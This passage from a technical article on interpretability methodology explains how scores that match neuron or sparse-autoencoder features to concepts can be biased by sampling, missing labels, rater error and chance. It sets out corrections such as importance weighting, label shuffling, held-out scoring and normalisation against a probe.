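| 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − *g*)²⁵, where *g* is the activation rate, because doubling the labels adds a label to a share *g* of all inputs. The close agreement suggests that the score falls only when an added label lands on a random input in the sample. This would happen more often with a larger sample, but the average fall would still be tiny. At an activation rate of 0.1%, the average fall was 0.0002, well below the cut-off of 0.001, while correlation on all inputs fell by 0.15.

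Real units gave similar results. The sampled correlation fell for 93% and 94% of units in the two set-ups with bird concepts, which are fairly common, but for only 45% to 51% in the other six. In the experiment on units with known concepts, sampling lowered correlation's average meta-AUPRC from 0.88 to 0.66. On the ImageNet classifier with 400 broader categories and annotated labels, it fell from 0.94 to 0.44. Spearman correlation did better on the samples (0.34 against 0.09), probably because they contain fewer inputs where the concept is absent and the unit is inactive.

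Huang and colleagues took explanations that had all scored at least 0.8 on samples of this kind and tested them on other text. To measure recall, they generated sentences that fitted each explanation and counted how many activated the neuron. To measure precision, they took existing text that activated the neuron and had a model judge whether it fitted the explanation. Recall was 0.64 and precision was 0.50, which gives an F1 of 0.56. For a unit that is either on or off and rarely on, those values would mean a correlation of about 0.57 on all inputs, well below 0.8.

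Oikarinen and colleagues plausibly attribute this gap to the sampling, but it could have other causes. Correlation gives more weight to strong activations, which the explanations may describe better than weak ones. And if researchers select neurons for their high scores on small samples, some of those scores will be high by luck.

### Balanced samples

Another approach is to test equal numbers of inputs with and without the concept. This inflates precision for rare concepts, because precision depends on the base rate. A unit that is active on 90% of a concept's inputs and 10% of other inputs has a precision of 0.9 on such a sample, but only 0.083 if the concept is present in 1% of inputs.

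If researchers balance the sample by the unit's activity instead, precision is reliable and recall is inflated. This applies to *detection scoring*, in which a language model reads an explanation and picks out the text examples that should activate the feature. EleutherAI describes a version that draws five activating examples "from deciles of the activation distribution" and 20 random non-activating ones, then shows the model a random mix of five at a time. Detection needs less text than predicting every activation, so smaller and faster models can do it. It also tests weaker activations, which raters miss if they look only at the strongest ones.

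The sample still contains far more activity than ordinary text. Activating examples make up a fifth of it if there are five in total, and about 70% if there are five from each decile. Suppose an explanation fits 90% of activating examples and 10% of the others. On a sample that is half activating examples, recall and F1 would both be 0.9. On the full data, if the feature is active on 1% of inputs, recall would be 0.083 and F1 0.15. Plain accuracy on the half-and-half sample equals simulation-direction balanced accuracy on the full data, so it favours broad labels in the same way.

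The correction for recall is

recall = *αP* ÷ (*αP* + (1 − *α*)*f*),

where *α* is the activation rate, *P* the precision and *f* the share of inactive inputs that the label fits. The network provides *α* without any labelling, but estimating *f* can take many inputs. If an explanation fits none of 20 non-activating examples, *f* could still be as high as 14% (with 95% confidence). For a feature that is active on 1% of inputs, even perfect precision would then be compatible with a recall anywhere from 0.07 to 1. To have a 95% chance of seeing one error from a label that is twice too broad, a researcher needs about 300 inactive inputs at an activation rate of 1%, and about 3,000 at 0.1%.

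### Images generated from the label

Researchers can use an image generator to make pictures of a concept instead of searching a dataset for them. *CoSy* (Kopf et al., 2024) generates images from a unit's label and compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary dataset images, which serve as controls. It reports the area under the ROC curve and the difference in mean activation.

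*Contrastive Semantic Projection* uses the same kind of ROC area. It also divides the mean activation on the generated images by the unit's highest activation in the dataset, so that units with different scales can be compared.

Generated images can separate concepts that usually occur together. In an example from *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, a unit responds to cartons but gets the label "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. Images generated from the prompt "cat" will mostly show cats without cartons, so they should activate the unit weakly.

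The method's weakness is that it counts every control as a negative, even though some contain the concept. Suppose a unit responds to every cat and nothing else, and a researcher compares 100 generated cats with 10,000 controls.

| Controls that show a cat | Apparent precision | ROC area | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The unit is perfect, but its apparent precision is low because the unmarked cats count as false positives. IoU equals the apparent precision here because all the generated cats activate the unit. ROC area and the difference in means hardly change, so they suit this kind of test better. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that evaluations with generated inputs mostly use scores like these, which fail the missing-labels check.

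The same tolerance hides labels that are too narrow. If the researcher generates black cats instead, they all activate the unit and the controls stay the same, so "black cat" gets the same scores as "cat". If the unit responded slightly more strongly to black cats, the difference in means would be larger for the narrower label.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the controls and reports only how often generated images activate the unit. This *activation rate on generated images* estimates recall. One unit in ResNet-18 had a rate of 0.98 for "curly dense coat" and 0.26 for "small round beards", so the rate can be used to reject a label that doesn't fit, but not to tell whether a more general label would be better. For a unit in another image classifier, the paper's method gave specific descriptions such as "short dense coat", while earlier methods gave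 coarser ones such as "dog". If the unit responds to all dogs, both labels could have a rate near 1.

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, their method had a mean rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods. Part of this lead must come from the method's use of the same rate to discard labels that fit poorly.

Harder controls would make such tests more informative. For a unit labelled "black cat", they could include cats of other colours. A researcher would have to choose these controls by their content alone. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* looks for images that resemble a unit's strongest inputs but activate it less than average, and uses them to choose better labels. Those images wouldn't work as controls, because the method picks them for their low activations and any label would score well against them.

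Alternatively, a model can label both the generated images and the controls. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this because it removes the unmarked examples, which makes scores such as correlation or F1 usable.

### Weight each input by the inverse of its chance of selection

Oversampling active inputs doesn't distort the score if the calculation corrects for it. Each sampled input gets a weight of 1 divided by its probability of selection, so that it also represents similar inputs that were left out.

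In the worked example, a researcher could label 500 of the 1,000 active inputs and 500 of the 99,000 inactive ones. An active input then has a weight of 2 and an inactive one a weight of 198. A typical sample would give these results:

| Label | Active inputs with the label | Inactive inputs with the label | Unweighted F1 | Weighted "both" | Weighted "concept only" | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
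| A (partial match) | 300 | 2 | 0.75 | 600 | 396 | 0.60 |
| B (too broad) | 500 | 45 | 0.96 | 1,000 | 8,910 | 0.18 |
| C (too narrow) | 50 | 0 | 0.18 | 100 | 0 | 0.18 |

With weights, 1% of the labels is enough to match the three F1 scores on the full data. The same weights also correct IoU, correlation and the other scores that depend on the two-by-two table.

A's estimated recall is fragile, however, because it depends on two inactive inputs. The true recall is 0.6, but the estimate would be 0.75 if the sample happened to contain one such input and 0.43 if it contained four. Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate can still vary widely between samples when a few inputs have very large weights.

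Oikarinen and colleagues reduce this variation in their crowd-sourced study by choosing inputs more carefully. Correlation averages one product per input, of the rescaled activation and the rescaled label. Inputs with large products affect the average most, so those are the ones worth paying to label. The true labels aren't available in advance, so the method has four steps:

1. SigLIP estimates how likely each image is to show the concept.
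2. The chance of selecting an image is proportional to the size of the product of its rescaled activation and rescaled estimate, plus a small constant (0.001) meant to give every image some chance.
3. Raters label the selected images.
4. The researchers calculate the mean and standard deviation of the labels, and then the correlation, with weights that undo the uneven selection.

Oikarinen and colleagues found that this technique, *importance sampling*, needed about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling for the same error, both in simulations with known labels and in a test with real raters. The test with raters covered only five neurons in a ResNet-50, chosen for their clear concepts, such as "lizard". Without a model like SigLIP, researchers can select images by their squared activation, which worked less well but still much better than uniform sampling. If SigLIP misses many images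 of a concept that don't activate the unit, the estimate will depend on a few heavily weighted images, as with A.

### Mistakes by raters

Rating errors matter most for rare concepts. The workers in this test gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. If 100 of 10,000 images show a concept, one rater with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 others.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present, using Bayes' rule. With a prior of 1%, two "yes" ratings raise the probability to

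0.87² × 0.01 ÷ (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31.

With a prior of 50%, the result would be 0.98. Using SigLIP to set each image's prior cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

With both techniques, they settled on 90 images per unit and two raters per image, which cost $0.72 per unit-label pair. They expected the average error to be about 12% of the true correlation if they used SigLIP's priors and 16% if they used a uniform prior of 1%. A study of 1,000 pairs cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 without the two techniques. The later version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), calls the first technique Model-Guided Importance Sampling. According to Papernotes' summary, that version cuts the cost by a smaller factor, about 40, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160.

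The study compared five ways of labelling 100 neurons in each of two ImageNet classifiers. Linear Explanations, a method by two of the study's researchers, had the highest mean correlation on both. But it chooses its labels with SigLIP, so SigLIP's priors may favour it. With the uniform prior, which is fairer, its lead on ResNet-50 was small. It scored 0.178 and Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.158, with standard errors of 0.011 and 0.013.

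Oikarinen and colleagues also report that the methods kept the same order when human ratings replaced SigLIP's labels. This holds for one classifier with the uniform prior, but on ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect rose from fourth place to second. SigLIP's labels are therefore a useful guide, but they don't fully replace human ratings when methods have similar scores.

### Estimate precision and recall from separate sources

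The other fix avoids labelling inactive inputs. Raters or a model judge a random sample of the inputs that activate the unit, which gives precision. Generated inputs give recall, and the two are combined into F1, as in the study by Huang and colleagues. This method uses no controls, so it avoids the problem of unmarked examples among them.

B behaves like the label "animal" on a unit for cats. Every active input fits the label, so precision is 1. If a tenth of the generated animals are cats, recall is 0.1 and F1 is 0.18, the same as on the full data.

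Precision and recall have to use the same threshold, and the sample for precision has to cover all the inputs that count as active, not only the strongest. Recall also depends on what the generator draws. If 40% of its pictures for "animal" showed cats, B's recall would be 0.4 and its F1 0.57, close to A's 0.60.

A simple calculation can reveal this kind of error, because precision, recall and the activation rate together imply a base rate:

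base rate = activation rate × precision ÷ recall.

With a recall of 0.4, this gives 0.01 × 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5% for "animal". The true figure is 10%, and labelling a few hundred random images would reveal the difference.

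## Compare a score with chance and with a trained probe

An IoU of 0.04 can be good evidence of a match or no evidence at all, depending on what an unrelated unit would score, how many units the researcher searched, and how well any method could read the concept from the same activations.

### The score of an unrelated unit

Suppose a unit with activation rate *α* has no relation to a concept with base rate *b*. On average, a share *αb* of the inputs then falls in "both", and the union covers a share *α* + *b* − *αb*. The expected IoU is therefore about

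*αb* ÷ (*α* + *b* − *αb*).

If the neuron's firing rate and the concept's frequency are both 1%, the IoU expected by chance is 0.0001 ÷ 0.0199 = 0.005. If both are 30%, it is 0.09 ÷ 0.51 = 0.18. An IoU of 0.10 is therefore about 20 times the chance level in the first case and below it in the second.

### The best of many unrelated units

A researcher who searches a layer for the unit that best matches a concept reports the highest score, which can be far above the average by chance. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs contain the concept, and 10,000 unrelated units are each active on a random 100 inputs. A unit's active inputs include one with the concept on average, but there is about a 0.05% chance that they include six or more, so this will happen for about five of the 10,000 units. The best IoU is usually 6 ÷ 194 = 0.031 or 7 ÷ 193 = 0.036.

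The number of inputs matters a great deal, even if both rates stay at 1%.

| Inputs | Inputs with the concept | Average IoU | Typical IoU of the best of 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.031 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.012 |

Brain researchers have the same problem when they test thousands of points in a scan. A well-known 2009 study scanned a dead salmon and found apparent activity. *Go Figure* (2025) stresses that the study's message was to correct for the number of tests, and that many people have misquoted it as showing that brain scans are unreliable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing explanations of neural networks against those the same method produces from random computation.

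### Shuffle the labels and repeat the search

Real units have different activation rates and often respond to similar inputs, so the calculation above is only a guide. Shuffling gives an estimate for the actual units:

1. Reassign the concept's labels to the inputs at random.
2. Repeat the whole search, including any choice of threshold or formula, and record the best score.
3. Do this many times, for example 999.
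4. Compute *p* = (1 + the number of shuffles whose best score is at least the real one) ÷ (1 + the number of shuffles).

Shuffling the concept labels breaks only the link between units and concept. It keeps the base rate, the activation rates and the similarities between units. The *p*-value is the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels, divided by the total number of shuffles, with 1 added to both numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that adding 1 keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen level. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible *p* is 0.001. A researcher who tests 312 concepts and divides the usual 5% level by 312 needs a *p* of about 0.00016 or less, which takes at least 6,239 shuffles per concept.

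If the entries are pixels or tokens, the shuffle should move the labels of each image or document as a block. Neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label and similar activations, so shuffling labels one by one understates how much chance overlap varies and sets the reference too low.

### Choose the unit on one set of inputs and score it on another

Shuffling shows how high a score a search can find by luck, but it doesn't remove the luck from the winner's score. A researcher can do that by choosing the unit on one set of inputs and scoring it on another. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the winning unrelated unit's score would fall from about 0.031 to about 0.005 on new inputs, while the score of a unit that tracks the concept would fall little. The researcher should also use only the first set to choose the threshold and, if there is a choice, the formula.

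In a theoretical study of this problem, Yan and colleagues describe labelling a neuron as machine learning in reverse. Labelling starts with a function and searches for a concept that matches it, whereas training starts with labels and searches for a function that predicts them. This lets them derive generalization bounds for widely used similarity scores. These bounds limit how far a score on a sample can be from its value on all inputs of the same kind.

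A textbook bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives an idea of the sizes involved. If a researcher estimates recall for *m* candidates on *n* positives each, all the estimates are within

√(ln(40*m*) ÷ (2*n*))

of their true values with at least 95% confidence. With 100 positives, the margin is 0.14 for one candidate and 0.23 for 1,000. With 10,000 positives, it is 0.023 for 1,000 candidates. A larger search therefore widens the margin slowly, and a shortage of positives does more harm. (The bound covers the worst case, so actual errors are usually smaller.)

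### Put an interval on the result

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a held-out score. The researcher draws a sample of inputs from the scoring set, with replacement and of the same size as the set, then recomputes the score. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recomputed scores form a 95% confidence interval.

Suppose 20 held-out inputs contain the concept, and a unit is active on 12 of them and on 8 inputs without it. Its IoU is 12 ÷ 28 = 0.43, with an interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.61. With ten times as many inputs of every kind, the interval would be about 0.37 to 0.49. Adding only inputs that lack the concept and don't activate the unit would hardly narrow the interval, because IoU doesn't count them. A dataset of a million images can therefore give a very uncertain score for a rare concept.

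Bootstrap intervals have two further problems when there are very few positives. With three positives, about 5% of the resamples contain none, which leaves recall undefined. Drawing positives and negatives separately prevents this. If there are five positives and the unit is active on all of them, every resample gives a recall of 1, so the interval has no width. An exact binomial interval, which runs from 0.48 to 1, is better here. For pixels and tokens, the bootstrap should draw whole images or documents, for the same reason as in the shuffle.

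### Matching autoencoder features to annotated attributes

Klotz and colleagues used an untrained autoencoder as their chance reference. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The concepts were 312 bird attributes from the CUB dataset and 80 object types from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. For each concept, they found the feature with the highest F1, then averaged these F1 scores over the concepts to get a *matching score*.

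Klotz and colleagues also joined features with OR, in groups of at most three in most tests, and these groups beat single features for all four types of autoencoder. One reason is that a feature's maximum F1 falls below 1 when its activation rate differs from the concept's base rate. The autoencoders mostly had 32 active features per image, so the average feature in a dictionary of 4,096 is active on 0.8% of images. Klotz and colleagues chose 32 because birds have 32 attributes on average, which means that the average attribute covers about 10% of the images. A single feature active on 0.8% of images could reach an F1 of only about 0.14 for such an attribute.

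For one autoencoder on COCO, joining the ten features with the best individual F1 gave scores of 0.08 and 0.16 at two dictionary sizes, while choosing features step by step to complement each other gave 0.34 and 0.40. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per group, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer.

But OR can't repair every kind of split. In their own example, "striped belly" is divided between a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies. Joining these with OR would cover any bird with stripes or a visible belly, but the attribute requires AND. OR works if each feature covers a different subset of the concept's images, such as striped bellies on different species.

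### Subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder

An autoencoder with random weights also gets a higher matching score as its dictionary grows, because a larger dictionary offers more chances of a lucky match. Klotz and colleagues found that the score rose steadily from 128 to 4,096 features for both image models and both collections. They therefore subtract the untrained autoencoder's score from the trained one's before comparing dictionary sizes.

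Subtracting the best untrained score probably penalizes large dictionaries too much. Suppose a trained autoencoder's best feature for a concept has an F1 of 0.60 in both a small and a large dictionary, while the best untrained feature scores 0.10 in the small one and 0.25 in the large one. The corrected score falls from 0.50 to 0.35, although the match is as good as before. A chance match raises the best score only if it scores higher than the real match. On the bird data with CLIP, the corrected scores of two types of autoencoder peaked at 256 and 512 features and then declined, and this penalty could explain part of the decline.

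When Klotz and colleagues compared scores on trained and untrained autoencoders, they also included random activations. The results were as follows.

| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score, single features or groups | F1 with annotated concepts | Clear drop for untrained and random |
| TAPAScore | response to edited images | Near zero for untrained and random |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | how well features predict attributes | Little difference on birds, but a drop on COCO |
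| MonoSemanticity score | similarity of the images that activate a feature | Little difference on either collection |
| CKNNA | whether similar images stay close together | Higher for untrained than for trained |

The MonoSemanticity score describes single features and wasn't designed to rate a whole autoencoder, as the paper acknowledges. CKNNA's result is also unsurprising, because random projections tend to preserve distances.

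### Random networks and partly random autoencoders

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the network itself and then trained autoencoders on its activations. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either randomized the vectors that represent each token too or left them unchanged. In another version, they used the model's weights from before training. As a control, they fed random noise to a trained model in place of its token vectors.

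A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used that explanation to judge whether marked tokens activate the feature. For the largest model, the areas under the ROC curve for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low. The smallest model's result agrees with Heap and colleagues' account of *Towards Monosemanticity*, where such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

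The scores for random networks may be correct. A random network still turns each token into a consistent pattern, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a single word, and "activates on this word" is a correct explanation of that feature. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, while in random ones the features mostly kept activating on one or a few tokens. A high score can therefore show that an explanation fits without showing that the network learned anything complex.

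Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language models trained but fixed part of the autoencoder at random values. One version fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and another fixed the decoder, which holds the features' directions. A third let the directions move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random start. They report these results for the baselines and for full training:

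| Test | Partly random baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding features that predict a concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines are much stronger than an untrained autoencoder, because training still adjusts the rest of their weights. The limit of 0.8 also allows more movement than it may seem to. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given target, and moving it to the limit can raise its similarity to the target to about 0.6. The results still justify running such a baseline, since a lead of 0.03 is weak evidence that the learned directions matter.

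Klotz and colleagues probably found a clearer gap because their untrained autoencoder was entirely random and because they tested features against concepts that people had chosen in advance. Automated explanations, by contrast, can describe whatever a feature tracks, including a single word.

### Test concepts that occur together

Shuffling the labels or testing on held-out images does not show whether a unit responds to the concept or to something that usually appears with it. For example, Klotz and colleagues matched one feature to "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most all showed tennis scenes, and one had neither a visible ball nor the label. The association between tennis scenes and balls would raise the feature's score on any new collection of ordinary photographs.

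Their pairs of images that differ in one attribute, which they made with an image generator, test for this. The bird set, synCUB, has 2,933 pairs in which one attribute replaces another, such as a spotted breast in place of a plain one. The other set, synCOCO, has 2,534 pairs in which the generator removed one kind of object from a scene. For each pair, they record whether the matching group of features switches on (+1), switches off (−1) or stays the same (0). Then

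TAPAScore = mean change for the added attribute − mean change for the removed attribute.

A feature that responds to tennis scenes would stay active after the ball disappears, so it would score 0. The highest possible score is 2 for the birds but 1 for COCO, where nothing is added, so scores from the two sets aren't directly comparable.

A better match on ordinary images didn't always mean a better response to the edits. For Top-K autoencoders on birds with CLIP, the corrected matching score kept rising as the number of features grew to 2,048, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The drop was milder with DINOv2. Some of it may reflect lucky matches rather than co-occurring concepts, because a larger search finds more lucky matches and the edited images expose both problems. Across all the autoencoders, the two scores were positively correlated on birds, but on COCO the correlation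 was close to zero for groups and negative for single features.

TAPAScore averages signed changes, so flips in opposite directions cancel out, and the flip rate is worth reporting separately. The edits also flipped the groups for attributes that hadn't changed, in 21% of cases on birds and 12% on COCO. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but 21% is a lot for a group that is supposed to track one attribute. Some of these flips may come from faulty edits. In a blind check of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, reviewers rejected 10.7%.

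### Divide by the score of a linear probe

A low F1 can mean that no single unit tracks the concept, or that the layer doesn't contain the information. A linear probe can help distinguish these cases because it uses all the layer's activations. Klotz and colleagues trained a probe for every attribute, and all their autoencoders scored well below the probes. Much of the information about the attributes was therefore present, but neither single features nor small groups of features captured it.

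In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) score features relative to a probe. They split each image into 256 patches and find the feature whose active patches best match each class, such as "grass" or "ceiling". They then divide that feature's F1 by the F1 of a probe for the same class. *Normalized F1* is the average of these ratios over the classes where the probe's F1 is above 0.6.

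The division corrects for how easily a linear method can read each class from the network. If a feature has an F1 of 0.52 where the probe has 0.65, the ratio is 0.80. A feature with an F1 of 0.63 where the probe has 0.90 gets only 0.70, because it falls further short of the probe. The cut-off of 0.6 excludes classes that the probe can barely detect, where dividing by a tiny probe F1 could make a useless feature look good.

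Mencattini and colleagues' new autoencoder, which takes neighbouring patches into account, raised normalized F1 for the Top-K type from 57.5% to 65.4% on ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes. The standard deviations over five training runs were 1.1 and 1.9 points. Better reconstruction can also come with worse features by this measure. When they let the standard Top-K autoencoder use 256 active features per patch instead of 16, it reproduced 91% of the variance in the activations instead of 70%, but normalized F1 fell to 48.0%.

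In both comparisons, the network and its probes stay the same, so dividing by the probe's F1 only changes how much each class counts. This correction matters more when comparing layers, networks or concepts. The ratio can exceed 1 because a probe trained to predict labels may not have the best threshold for F1.

Normalized F1 doesn't correct for chance, and the chance level can be high in Mencattini and colleagues' evaluation. They compute each class's F1 only on images that contain the class, which leaves out false positives in all other images. If a class covers 30% of the patches in its images, a feature that is always active has a precision of 0.3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.46. If the probe's F1 is 0.90, the feature's normalized F1 is 51%.

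Using both references removes this advantage:

(score − chance level) ÷ (probe's score − chance level).

If the best score after shuffling is 0.46, the feature that is always active gets 0. A feature with an F1 of 0.70 gets (0.70 − 0.46) ÷ (0.90 − 0.46) = 0.55, where 0.90 is the probe's score. Dividing 0.70 by the probe's score alone would give 0.78.
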